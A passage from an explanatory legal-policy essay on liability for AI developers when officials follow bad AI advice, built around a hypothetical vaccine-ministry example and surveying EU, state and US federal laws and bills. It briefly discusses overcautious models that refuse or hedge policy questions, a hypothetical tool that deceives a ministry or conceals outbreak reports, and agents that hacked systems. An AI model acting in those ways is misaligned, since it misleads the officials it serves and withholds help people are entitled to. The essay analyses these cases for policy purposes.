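*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) takes the opposite view, concluding from case studies of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. If a good testing record cut the families' chance of winning to 10%, the developer in the example would pay only $2 million in total and would investigate. In the *Raine* case, OpenAI relies on such a record, saying it tested its GPT-4o model thoroughly, while the complaint alleges that it compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.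 But good records mainly help a developer that fixes the problems it finds. Regulators in industries such as nuclear energy and aviation also require safety records, so companies there have less freedom to remain ignorant.

### Rules that depend on knowledge

Developers have the strongest incentive to avoid investigating their systems when liability depends on what they knew. Henderson and colleagues point to copyright cases in which courts held websites liable only if they knew of specific violations, not just that violations were probably happening somewhere on the site. If courts treated punitive damages the same way, a developer that knew only that its tool sometimes made mistakes might escape them, but one that had seen the tool give deadly vaccine advice in a test might not. Henderson and colleagues warn that developers may therefore avoid "inquiring into what their model says or why".

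Correcting a model can create the same problem. A developer that retrains its model to stop making a particular false claim reduces the harm but also creates evidence that the developer knew about the claim.

Under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This would cover a developer that cancelled a test because it expected bad results, but not one that never thought about vaccine advice. For defamation by AI, Henderson and colleagues propose that courts ask whether the company used standard practices to reduce false statements, instead of asking about anyone's state of mind. Ignorance would then no longer be a defence.

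### Protecting the information

The table applies four rules to the $1 million investigation. The last column shows the most the developer would spend on the repair after finding the flaw, if the repair were no longer cheap. The repair prevents $10 million of harm.

| Rule | Cost of not investigating | Cost of investigating and making a cheap repair | Most it would spend on the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
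| Ordinary liability | $4 million | $7 million | $6 million |
| $5 million fine for not investigating | $9 million | $7 million | $6 million |
| Families cannot use the findings in court | $4 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Automatic liability if there are no records | $20 million | $7 million | $6 million |

#### Mandatory testing

Any fine above $3 million is enough to make the developer investigate if inspectors always notice when it hasn't. But the developer could still test its system with only easy questions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* therefore proposes both documentation duties and outside scrutiny.

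Ramakrishnan considers several penalties a legislature could add to ordinary damages. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its executives could be personally liable for not hiring evaluators. He doubts that these changes would be enough, because they all depend on a finding that the developer wrongfully caused harm, which the families in the ministry example might never obtain. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

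#### Protected incident reports

Companies sometimes bury the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The paper suggests that developers send anonymised reports to a government database, which would publish general trends and advice.

From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let makers of certain medical devices file summaries of injuries and malfunctions in a database that the public could not see. The database received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits were more likely when a device had more public reports, but not when it had more hidden ones.

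Confidentiality can therefore remove much of the legal risk of reporting. But many doctors did not know the FDA database existed, so they could not use it to choose safer devices. Keeping ministries from seeing reports about AI advice would be similarly dangerous. A regulator could publish the type of error and the affected model version but bar the families from using the report itself in court. The families could still seek the ministry's own logs.

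The table shows another drawback of this protection. The developer becomes willing to investigate, but the most it would spend on the repair falls from $6 million to $2 million, so the regulator would need the power to order repairs.

#### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can find flaws that a developer would rather not look for. But the evaluator's report may become evidence against the developer, so the developer has a reason not to invite an evaluation. Evaluators who depend on the developer for access to its models also have a reason to avoid offending it. A legal right of access would address both problems, especially if the developer could not choose its own evaluator.

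#### Presuming the worst

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes that a developer that keeps its methods closed should have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm, while one that registered its methods with a public authority would have to meet a recognised standard. In the ministry example, neither the developer nor the families can prove what the minister would have done without the advice, so a developer with closed methods might have to pay even if the advice changed nothing.

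A narrower rule would presume against a developer only when it lacked records the law required it to keep. In the example, the developer would investigate if the families had more than a 35% chance of winning against a developer with no records. But if families sued in only 5% of cases, even automatic liability would cost the developer $1 million, compared with $1.3 million for investigating and making the repair. The presumption therefore has little effect when nobody learns that the ministry used an AI system. It also works badly for open-weight models, because their developers never have logs of what users do.

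China's experience with medical lawsuits points to a risk of broad presumptions against defendants. In 2002, its highest court shifted the burden of proof from patients to healthcare providers. Some providers responded with *defensive medicine*, care meant mainly to protect them from lawsuits, according to *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage*.

A legislature could combine these remedies by requiring tests for known dangers, protecting reports of unexpected ones, and applying the presumption only when legally required records are missing.

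### Suppressing small accidents

A small accident can reveal a flaw before the flaw causes a disaster. But liability may lead a developer to prevent small accidents without fixing the underlying flaw. Weil calls this a potential "Goodhart problem", after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it.

Suppose an advice tool sometimes invents statistics and sometimes conceals evidence against its recommendation. Each fault causes $2 million of expected harm, which the developer could pay for. The tool's general tendency to mislead also creates $100 million of expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. A cheap filter could remove the invented statistics but leave the larger danger almost unchanged. Fewer people would be hurt at first, but the public would also see fewer warning signs of the larger danger.

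Weil's reply relies on the elasticity in his formula for punitive damages, which gives larger awards for accidents closely linked to the large risk. Suppose the elasticity is 0.1 for invented statistics and 0.9 for concealed evidence. Of the $100 million in expected punitive damages, victims of invented statistics would then receive $10 million and victims of concealed evidence would receive $90 million. The filter would save the developer $10 million in punitive damages, compared with $50 million if a court ignored the elasticities and divided the money equally. If the court recalculated the shares for the filtered system, victims of concealed evidence would receive the full $100 million and the filter would save nothing.

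The reply depends on the same uncertain estimates of catastrophic risk as the rest of the formula, and it does not help if the developer suppresses both faults so well that nobody sues. Requiring developers to report near misses found in internal tests would preserve the warnings even then.

### Defensive design

Defensive design means changing a product to reduce the risk of lawsuits rather than the risk of harm. A developer worried about lawsuits over deaths from policy advice could stop serving governments, or make its model refuse policy questions or hedge every answer.

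Refusing to answer can lead to far more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the ministry has a 30% chance of ending the vaccination programme if it gets no advice. Correct advice lowers that chance to 10%, and bad advice, which the tool gives 1% of the time, raises it to 50%. A ministry that consults the tool then has a 10.4% chance of ending its programme, or 104 expected deaths. If the tool refuses to answer, the chance stays at 30%, or 300 expected deaths. Refusing saves the developer up to $20 million in expected damages but leads to 196 more expected deaths, and the families would have little prospect of suing the developer over the refusal.

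Henderson and colleagues describe a similar danger in defamation law. If developers cannot predict what a model will say about people, they might build systems that say only positive things, or nothing at all. Such a system could withhold true information about a sexual predator. Similarly, a tool that never criticised government programmes would be useless to a ministry whose vaccine was harming people.

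Developers lose less by adding a warning to an answer than by refusing to give one. Henderson and colleagues expect some developers to add standard warnings instead of improving accuracy, and then argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on the answer. Users often ignore such warnings. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make errors, but lawyers still cited cases it had invented, and a US court penalised them. If every answer carries the same warning, an official cannot use it to tell a well-supported answer from a guess. Marking the specific claims that are uncertain would be more useful.

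A developer could also stop serving the public sector, or give officials a more cautious version of its model. Jess Miers similarly warns in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* that liability could lead social media sites to monitor for vulnerable users and give them a different experience.

Small local authorities and health ministries in poor countries would lose more from any of these changes than a ministry with its own epidemiologists, because they have fewer experts to ask. Citizens would lose a way to check their government's claims. Some officials might switch to a downloaded model, which could be less accurate.

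There is little sign so far that leading models avoid politics altogether. In the persuasion tests described earlier, they never refused to argue for an assigned side, though doing so is different from advising a minister what to do. Most prominent chatbot lawsuits concern suicide or violence, so developers have had less legal reason to make models avoid policy questions.

### Evidence from medicine

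Doctors have faced the threat of lawsuits for much longer than AI developers. The US Military Health System allows an unusually good comparison between patients who can sue and those who cannot. Active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for malpractice, but their relatives and retired personnel can. All three groups can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how much care doctors provide because of legal risk. They examined hospital stays from 2003 to 2013 in a system with nearly 12 million patients over that period. To account for other differences between hospitals on and off base, they took the gap in care between active-duty patients in the two settings and subtracted the corresponding gap for patients who could sue in both. They also studied closures of base hospitals,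 which moved many active-duty patients to hospitals where they could sue.

Spending on hospital care was about 5% lower when military patients could not sue, and diagnostic testing was 22% lower, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). The researchers found no evidence that these patients had worse outcomes, including death and hospital readmission. They call the evidence suggestive. Military patients tend to be healthier than others, and their doctors are more likely to receive a salary than payment for each service.

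Liability could discourage AI developers from testing even though it can lead doctors to order more tests. A doctor's extra test examines the patient and helps show that the doctor was careful, whereas a developer's extra test examines its own product and may show that the product is dangerous. The medical result is still relevant to AI because it suggests that legal risk can produce costly precautions with no measurable benefit. For AI, these might include needless warnings and paperwork.

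Medical implants provide a closer parallel to AI developers no longer selling to the public sector. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials and had far more money. Other large suppliers also worried about liability, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits, with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. Implant patenting by US companies also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. That suggests the shortage of materials caused much of the decline. The suppliers'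 own innovation did not suffer, because implants were only a small part of their business.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any harm those devices would have done. In 1998 Congress exempted from liability suppliers that took no part in designing or producing implants. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later.

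The same thing could happen in AI. A developer sells one general-purpose model to many industries, as DuPont sold its materials. If ministries provide 1% of its revenue but most of its legal risk, it can stop selling to them without losing much revenue. A small deployer might go bankrupt, as Vitek did, and leave the developer as the only company worth suing. But copying the 1998 exemption would be a mistake if the developer could make the advice more accurate. DuPont did not design the jaw implants, whereas the AI developer trained the model that gave the bad advice.

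Lawsuits against the device makers themselves had more mixed effects. Galasso and Luo studied 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and found that defendants became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the affected category while a case was active. Cases lasted about seven years on average. Applications in other categories did not decline, and new products returned to their earlier rate about two years after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

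One possible reason for the delay is that some US states let plaintiffs present a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective. Delay for this reason would be especially harmful in AI, because the developer may be able to correct its model while other ministries are still using it. Barring families from using a correction to prove that the earlier version was defective would remove one reason to delay the correction. Families could still use the original advice and the developer's earlier test results as evidence.

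## How current and proposed laws treat indirect deaths

The ministry's logs and the developer's test results can help the families only if a law allows the families or a regulator to use that evidence to make the developer pay. The table shows how each law or bill would apply to the ministry example, assuming that the developer carelessly skipped the $5 million test, 1,000 people died, and the developer has annual revenue of $20 billion. It assumes a European ministry for the European laws and an American ministry for the American ones.

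| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reach the developer? | What someone would have to prove | Most the developer could owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December | Possibly, unless the advice is mere information | A defect that caused the deaths | Full damages |
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Clearly only if it designed the tool to deceive | Banned manipulation, or breach of another duty | $1.4 billion for manipulation, $600 million for most other breaches |
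| California SB 53 | In force | No | A broken duty to plan, report or tell the truth about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 316 | In force | Creates no new claim | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate | Probably | A defect or missing warning that caused the deaths | Full damages |
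| Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft | Probably | Carelessness or a defect that caused the deaths | Full damages |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Perhaps, if the tool is an agent | Harm that the agent caused | Damages |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Doubtful | An unintended action against a third party | Damages |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate proposal | No, because it covers hacking | Not applicable | Not applicable |
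| Illinois SB 3444 | In committee at its last recorded step | It would shield the developer | Intent or recklessness | Nothing without that proof |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model bill | Yes, for a large general-purpose model | That the model caused the deaths | Full damages and civil penalties |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill | Probably | A defect that caused the deaths | Full damages |

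"Full damages" means the amount the courts award, which may be far less than $10 million per death. The American entries also assume that the families overcome defenses based on the ministry's free choice and on the First Amendment, which a statute cannot override.

### The European Union

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for deaths and injuries that their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and earlier products fall under the old 1985 directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

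The directive counts software as a product, but its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of media files and e-books. The developer would argue that an answer about vaccination is information, like the horseradish advice in *Krone*. The families would reply that the defect is in the software, which read the ministry's infection data and reported a wrong figure. Their argument is good for a tool that analyses data but weaker for a chatbot that summarises published opinions.

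The directive also makes some things easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the families show that this is likely. But the hardest thing to prove in the ministry example is what a politician would have done without the advice, which is not a technical or scientific question. If there is only a 40% chance that the advice made the difference, the families may still lose.

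If the families win, the developer cannot reduce the damages by blaming the ministry, because the directive holds a manufacturer fully liable even when someone else's act contributed to the harm. The directive sets no maximum on damages, although national courts decide how much to award for a death. Claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Both limits could bar families' claims if the cancelled vaccine protected against cervical cancer, which can take decades to develop.

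The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. Its preamble, however, excluded harm that follows a human decision when the AI system only supplied advice, so the directive would not have helped the families of people who died after such a decision. The Commission reasoned that such harm could be traced to the person in the usual way, so the AI system made causation no harder to prove.

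#### Fines under the AI Act

The AI Act fines companies but doesn't make them compensate victims. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if the resulting decision causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The victim can be someone other than the person deceived, so the ban could cover a system that deceives a ministry into a decision that kills members of the public.

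Of the four versions of the ministry example, only the one in which the developer secretly plans to sell disease-monitoring systems clearly breaks this ban. An honest or careless error is not a purposeful technique. Even there, a regulator would have to show that the deception led officials to a decision they would not otherwise have made, though the regulator could act before anyone died.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on public health. The Commission might argue that a developer breached this duty if it never tested the advice its model gives governments. The developer would answer that one ministry's mistake is too small to be systemic.

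Axios reports that the EU has begun enforcing the act, including rules on disclosing AI interactions and labelling AI-generated content. Breaking those rules could lead to a fine after the ministry's decision, but the fine would be for the missing disclosure or label, not the deaths.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. These duties centre on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

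The ministry example involves 20 times that many deaths, but SB 53 counts deaths only if the model contributes to them in certain ways. It must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Giving officials bad advice that they then follow does not meet any of these conditions. A tool that concealed outbreak reports from the ministry would come closer, because the state could argue that the tool had escaped its user's control.

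SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. If the ministry's tool had merely repeated a discredited paper, the exclusion would probably apply. Either way, the families could not sue under the act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

Another California law, AB 316, stops those who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused harm autonomously. The ministry tool's developer would not need that argument, since it could blame the ministry. AB 316 would still let the developer dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault.

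#### New York's clause on human decisions

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature originally passed, in June 2025, addressed harms inflicted by an "intervening human actor." Such a harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and reasonable design or safety measures could have prevented it.

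The ministry example probably meets the last two conditions, because the tool was built to advise ministries and the $5 million test would have removed the flaw. Courts might disagree about whether advice that raises the chance of a decision from 30% to 50% is a substantial factor. But the clause could not have helped the families, because the bill covered only weapons and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

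Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, adopting that law's definition of catastrophic risk, and appear to have dropped the clause on human actors. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

### The largest fines and $10 billion of harm

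The next table compares the harm in the ministry example with the fines, including a daily fine that Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed for developers who skip federal safety evaluations. The EU fines are given as the percentages of worldwide revenue that apply to large companies.

| Fine | Amount for a developer with $20 billion of revenue | Share of the $10 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned manipulation: 7% of revenue | $1.4 billion | 14% |
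| EU AI Act, most other duties: 3% of revenue | $600 million | 6% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.03% |
| Blackburn's draft, one day without an evaluation | At least $1 million | 0.01% |

If the AI Act required the $5 million test and the fine for skipping it was $600 million, the developer would run the test as long as the chance of a fine was above about 0.8%. Under SB 53, a single fine would be too small to make the developer run the test, even if it was certain to pay the fine. A $1 million penalty may still be enough to make a company publish a safety plan, which costs much less than extensive testing.

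Blackburn's daily fine would total $5 million after five days and $20 million, the expected harm in the example, after 20 days. A developer that expected inspectors to notice if it skipped the evaluation would therefore do better to take part. But the evaluation might focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and never test the model's answers about vaccination.

### Illinois's proposed liability shield

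A dispute in Illinois concerned whether lawmakers should take away claims that families already have. SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). A developer could meet these requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a US federal agency. The law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

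Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that the liability shield would apply to harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also cover cases where a model helped someone make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. If the definition of these harms also includes deaths from bad advice, a developer that published the required documents but carelessly skipped the $5 million test would owe the victims' families nothing. Before release, the damages it could expect to pay would fall from as much as $20 million to zero. The bill had no means of enforcing the published safety plan.

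OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. Anthropic, a rival developer, opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and argued that a transparency law should also hold companies accountable.

Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Munis explains that the bill would also make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Some of the dead in the ministry example might be children, but this provision appears to be about children who use AI systems rather than those who lose access to a vaccine.

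The legal scholars who spoke to Munis opposed SB 3444. Lior said that a standard of intent or recklessness is unusual for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove when AI is involved. Weil, who has worked with New York and Rhode Island lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

Experts expected the bill to fail. The last action in the Illinois General Assembly's record is an extension of the bill's committee deadline to 24 April 2026. Illinois later passed a frontier model safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it is unclear whether that law includes anything from either rival proposal.

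### Proposals in Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, have argued that existing US liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws may be too weak and that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Families of those killed would then have to prove negligence.

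#### Treating AI as a product

Of the bills, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closest to treating the families' claim as an ordinary products liability case. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. The bill would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product.

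The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines an AI system to include software that makes or facilitates "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions". The ministry's tool fits that description. It is less certain whether the families could use the bill, because its section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer" and the people who died never bought or used the tool.

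The bill would also give them four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, so they might still be able to sue if they learned years later that the ministry had used AI. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts, they could collect from the deployer, which could then seek repayment from the developer. The right to collect from the deployer would be worth little if the deployer had only $100 million or was an immune government agency. The bill would apply even to harm that happened before Congress passed it.

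U.S. senators introduced *S. 2937* in 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee the same day. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, published in March 2026, would go further by allowing claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty over physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), victims of a "manifestly unreasonable" design would not have to show that a safer one existed. The families could use that rule if the tool gave confident recommendations on questions nobody had tested it on.

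The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, which would remove a defence from a developer whose tool had only quoted a discredited paper. Another provision would require independent auditors to check high-risk AI systems for political bias every year, and might provoke its own First Amendment challenge.

#### Bills about agents

Many proposals from the autumn of 2026 respond to AI agents that broke into computer systems. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Hawley said that if a recklessly made product crashed a hospital's emergency room, its makers should be responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The law professor Paul Ohm warned the senators that hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, a standard written for people. He recommended strict liability for developers.

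Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

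Advice to a ministry is not hacking, so this bill would not apply to the developer. It might apply if an agent had broken into the ministry's database and changed the infection figures. Prosecutors could then charge the developer over the break-in without proving what the minister would have done. The $10 billion of harm from the deaths would still require a separate claim, unless a court counted the deaths as losses caused by the hacking.

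Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) is another discussion draft about agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This might help the families, who are third parties, but a tool that answers one question is not an agent in the usual sense. The families would have a better argument if the tool had searched databases, chosen its own sources and compiled a briefing with little supervision.

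*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft sponsored by two Democrats and one Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The tool gave the ministry advice, and the ministry acted against the public's interests. The advice would count as an action against the people who later died only under a very broad reading of the draft.

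The bill's testing rules might do more for them. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the commerce secretary could block a model that failed to meet federal safety standards. If those standards covered public health advice, an evaluator could find the flaw before any ministry used the tool, and nobody would have to prove causation. Hashim and colleagues note that most of these measures would take 18 months to start. They also describe two competing bills with no comparable federal test. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release but rely on independent organisations for the testing, and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

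In September, a different group of Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would reverse the usual burden of proof in a negligence suit, where families have to identify the precaution the developer failed to take. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override might weaken families' position in states with generous liability rules. The three bills from Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE sponsors would not override stronger state laws.

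### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, offered state legislatures a model strict liability bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill treats advanced AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, so victims' families would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Unlike SB 53, it also covers deaths that don't involve weapons, crimes or loss of control, so the 1,000 deaths in the ministry example could count.

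Its threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over any 12 months. In the earlier example of 20 regional health boards with 50 deaths each, a court could add up the deaths from any 12 months even if it treated each region as a separate event. The 12-month count would be less useful for cervical cancer, where families would have to persuade the court that one decision counted as one event.

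The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. A small model built only to forecast outbreaks would be exempt, however many deaths it caused. Developers of open-weight models would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. The Future of Life Institute would exempt deployers and end users and cancel contracts that make them cover the developer's liability. The ministry and its contractor would therefore owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them.

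A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, takes a more conventional approach and sets no minimum number of deaths. It classifies a model and its harmful outputs as products, even if nobody foresaw the particular output. State courts could then no longer dismiss the families' claim by ruling that software is not a product. The families would still have to prove a defect and legal cause, and a court could exclude a company from liability if its contribution to the harm was too remote.

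One of the bill's tests for a defect favours the developer. A court would ask whether a person had a "genuine capacity" to understand the model and override it in time to prevent the harm, and the ministry could have rejected the advice at any time before ending the programme. The families could reply that officials cannot correct an error they have no way to notice. The families would have a stronger argument under the bill's test for adequate safety testing, which covers any high-risk field where the developer should expect people to use the model.

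The bill counts government bodies as possible deployers, so the ministry could share liability if its conduct was a legal cause of the deaths. But the bill does not expressly remove official immunity. If that immunity remained, joint liability could leave the developer paying almost all the damages.

Developers would also have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records, a court could assume that they would have supported the families' claim that the model was defective. That assumption would help the families prove that the developer had skipped the $5 million test, but they would still need other evidence that the minister would have continued the programme.
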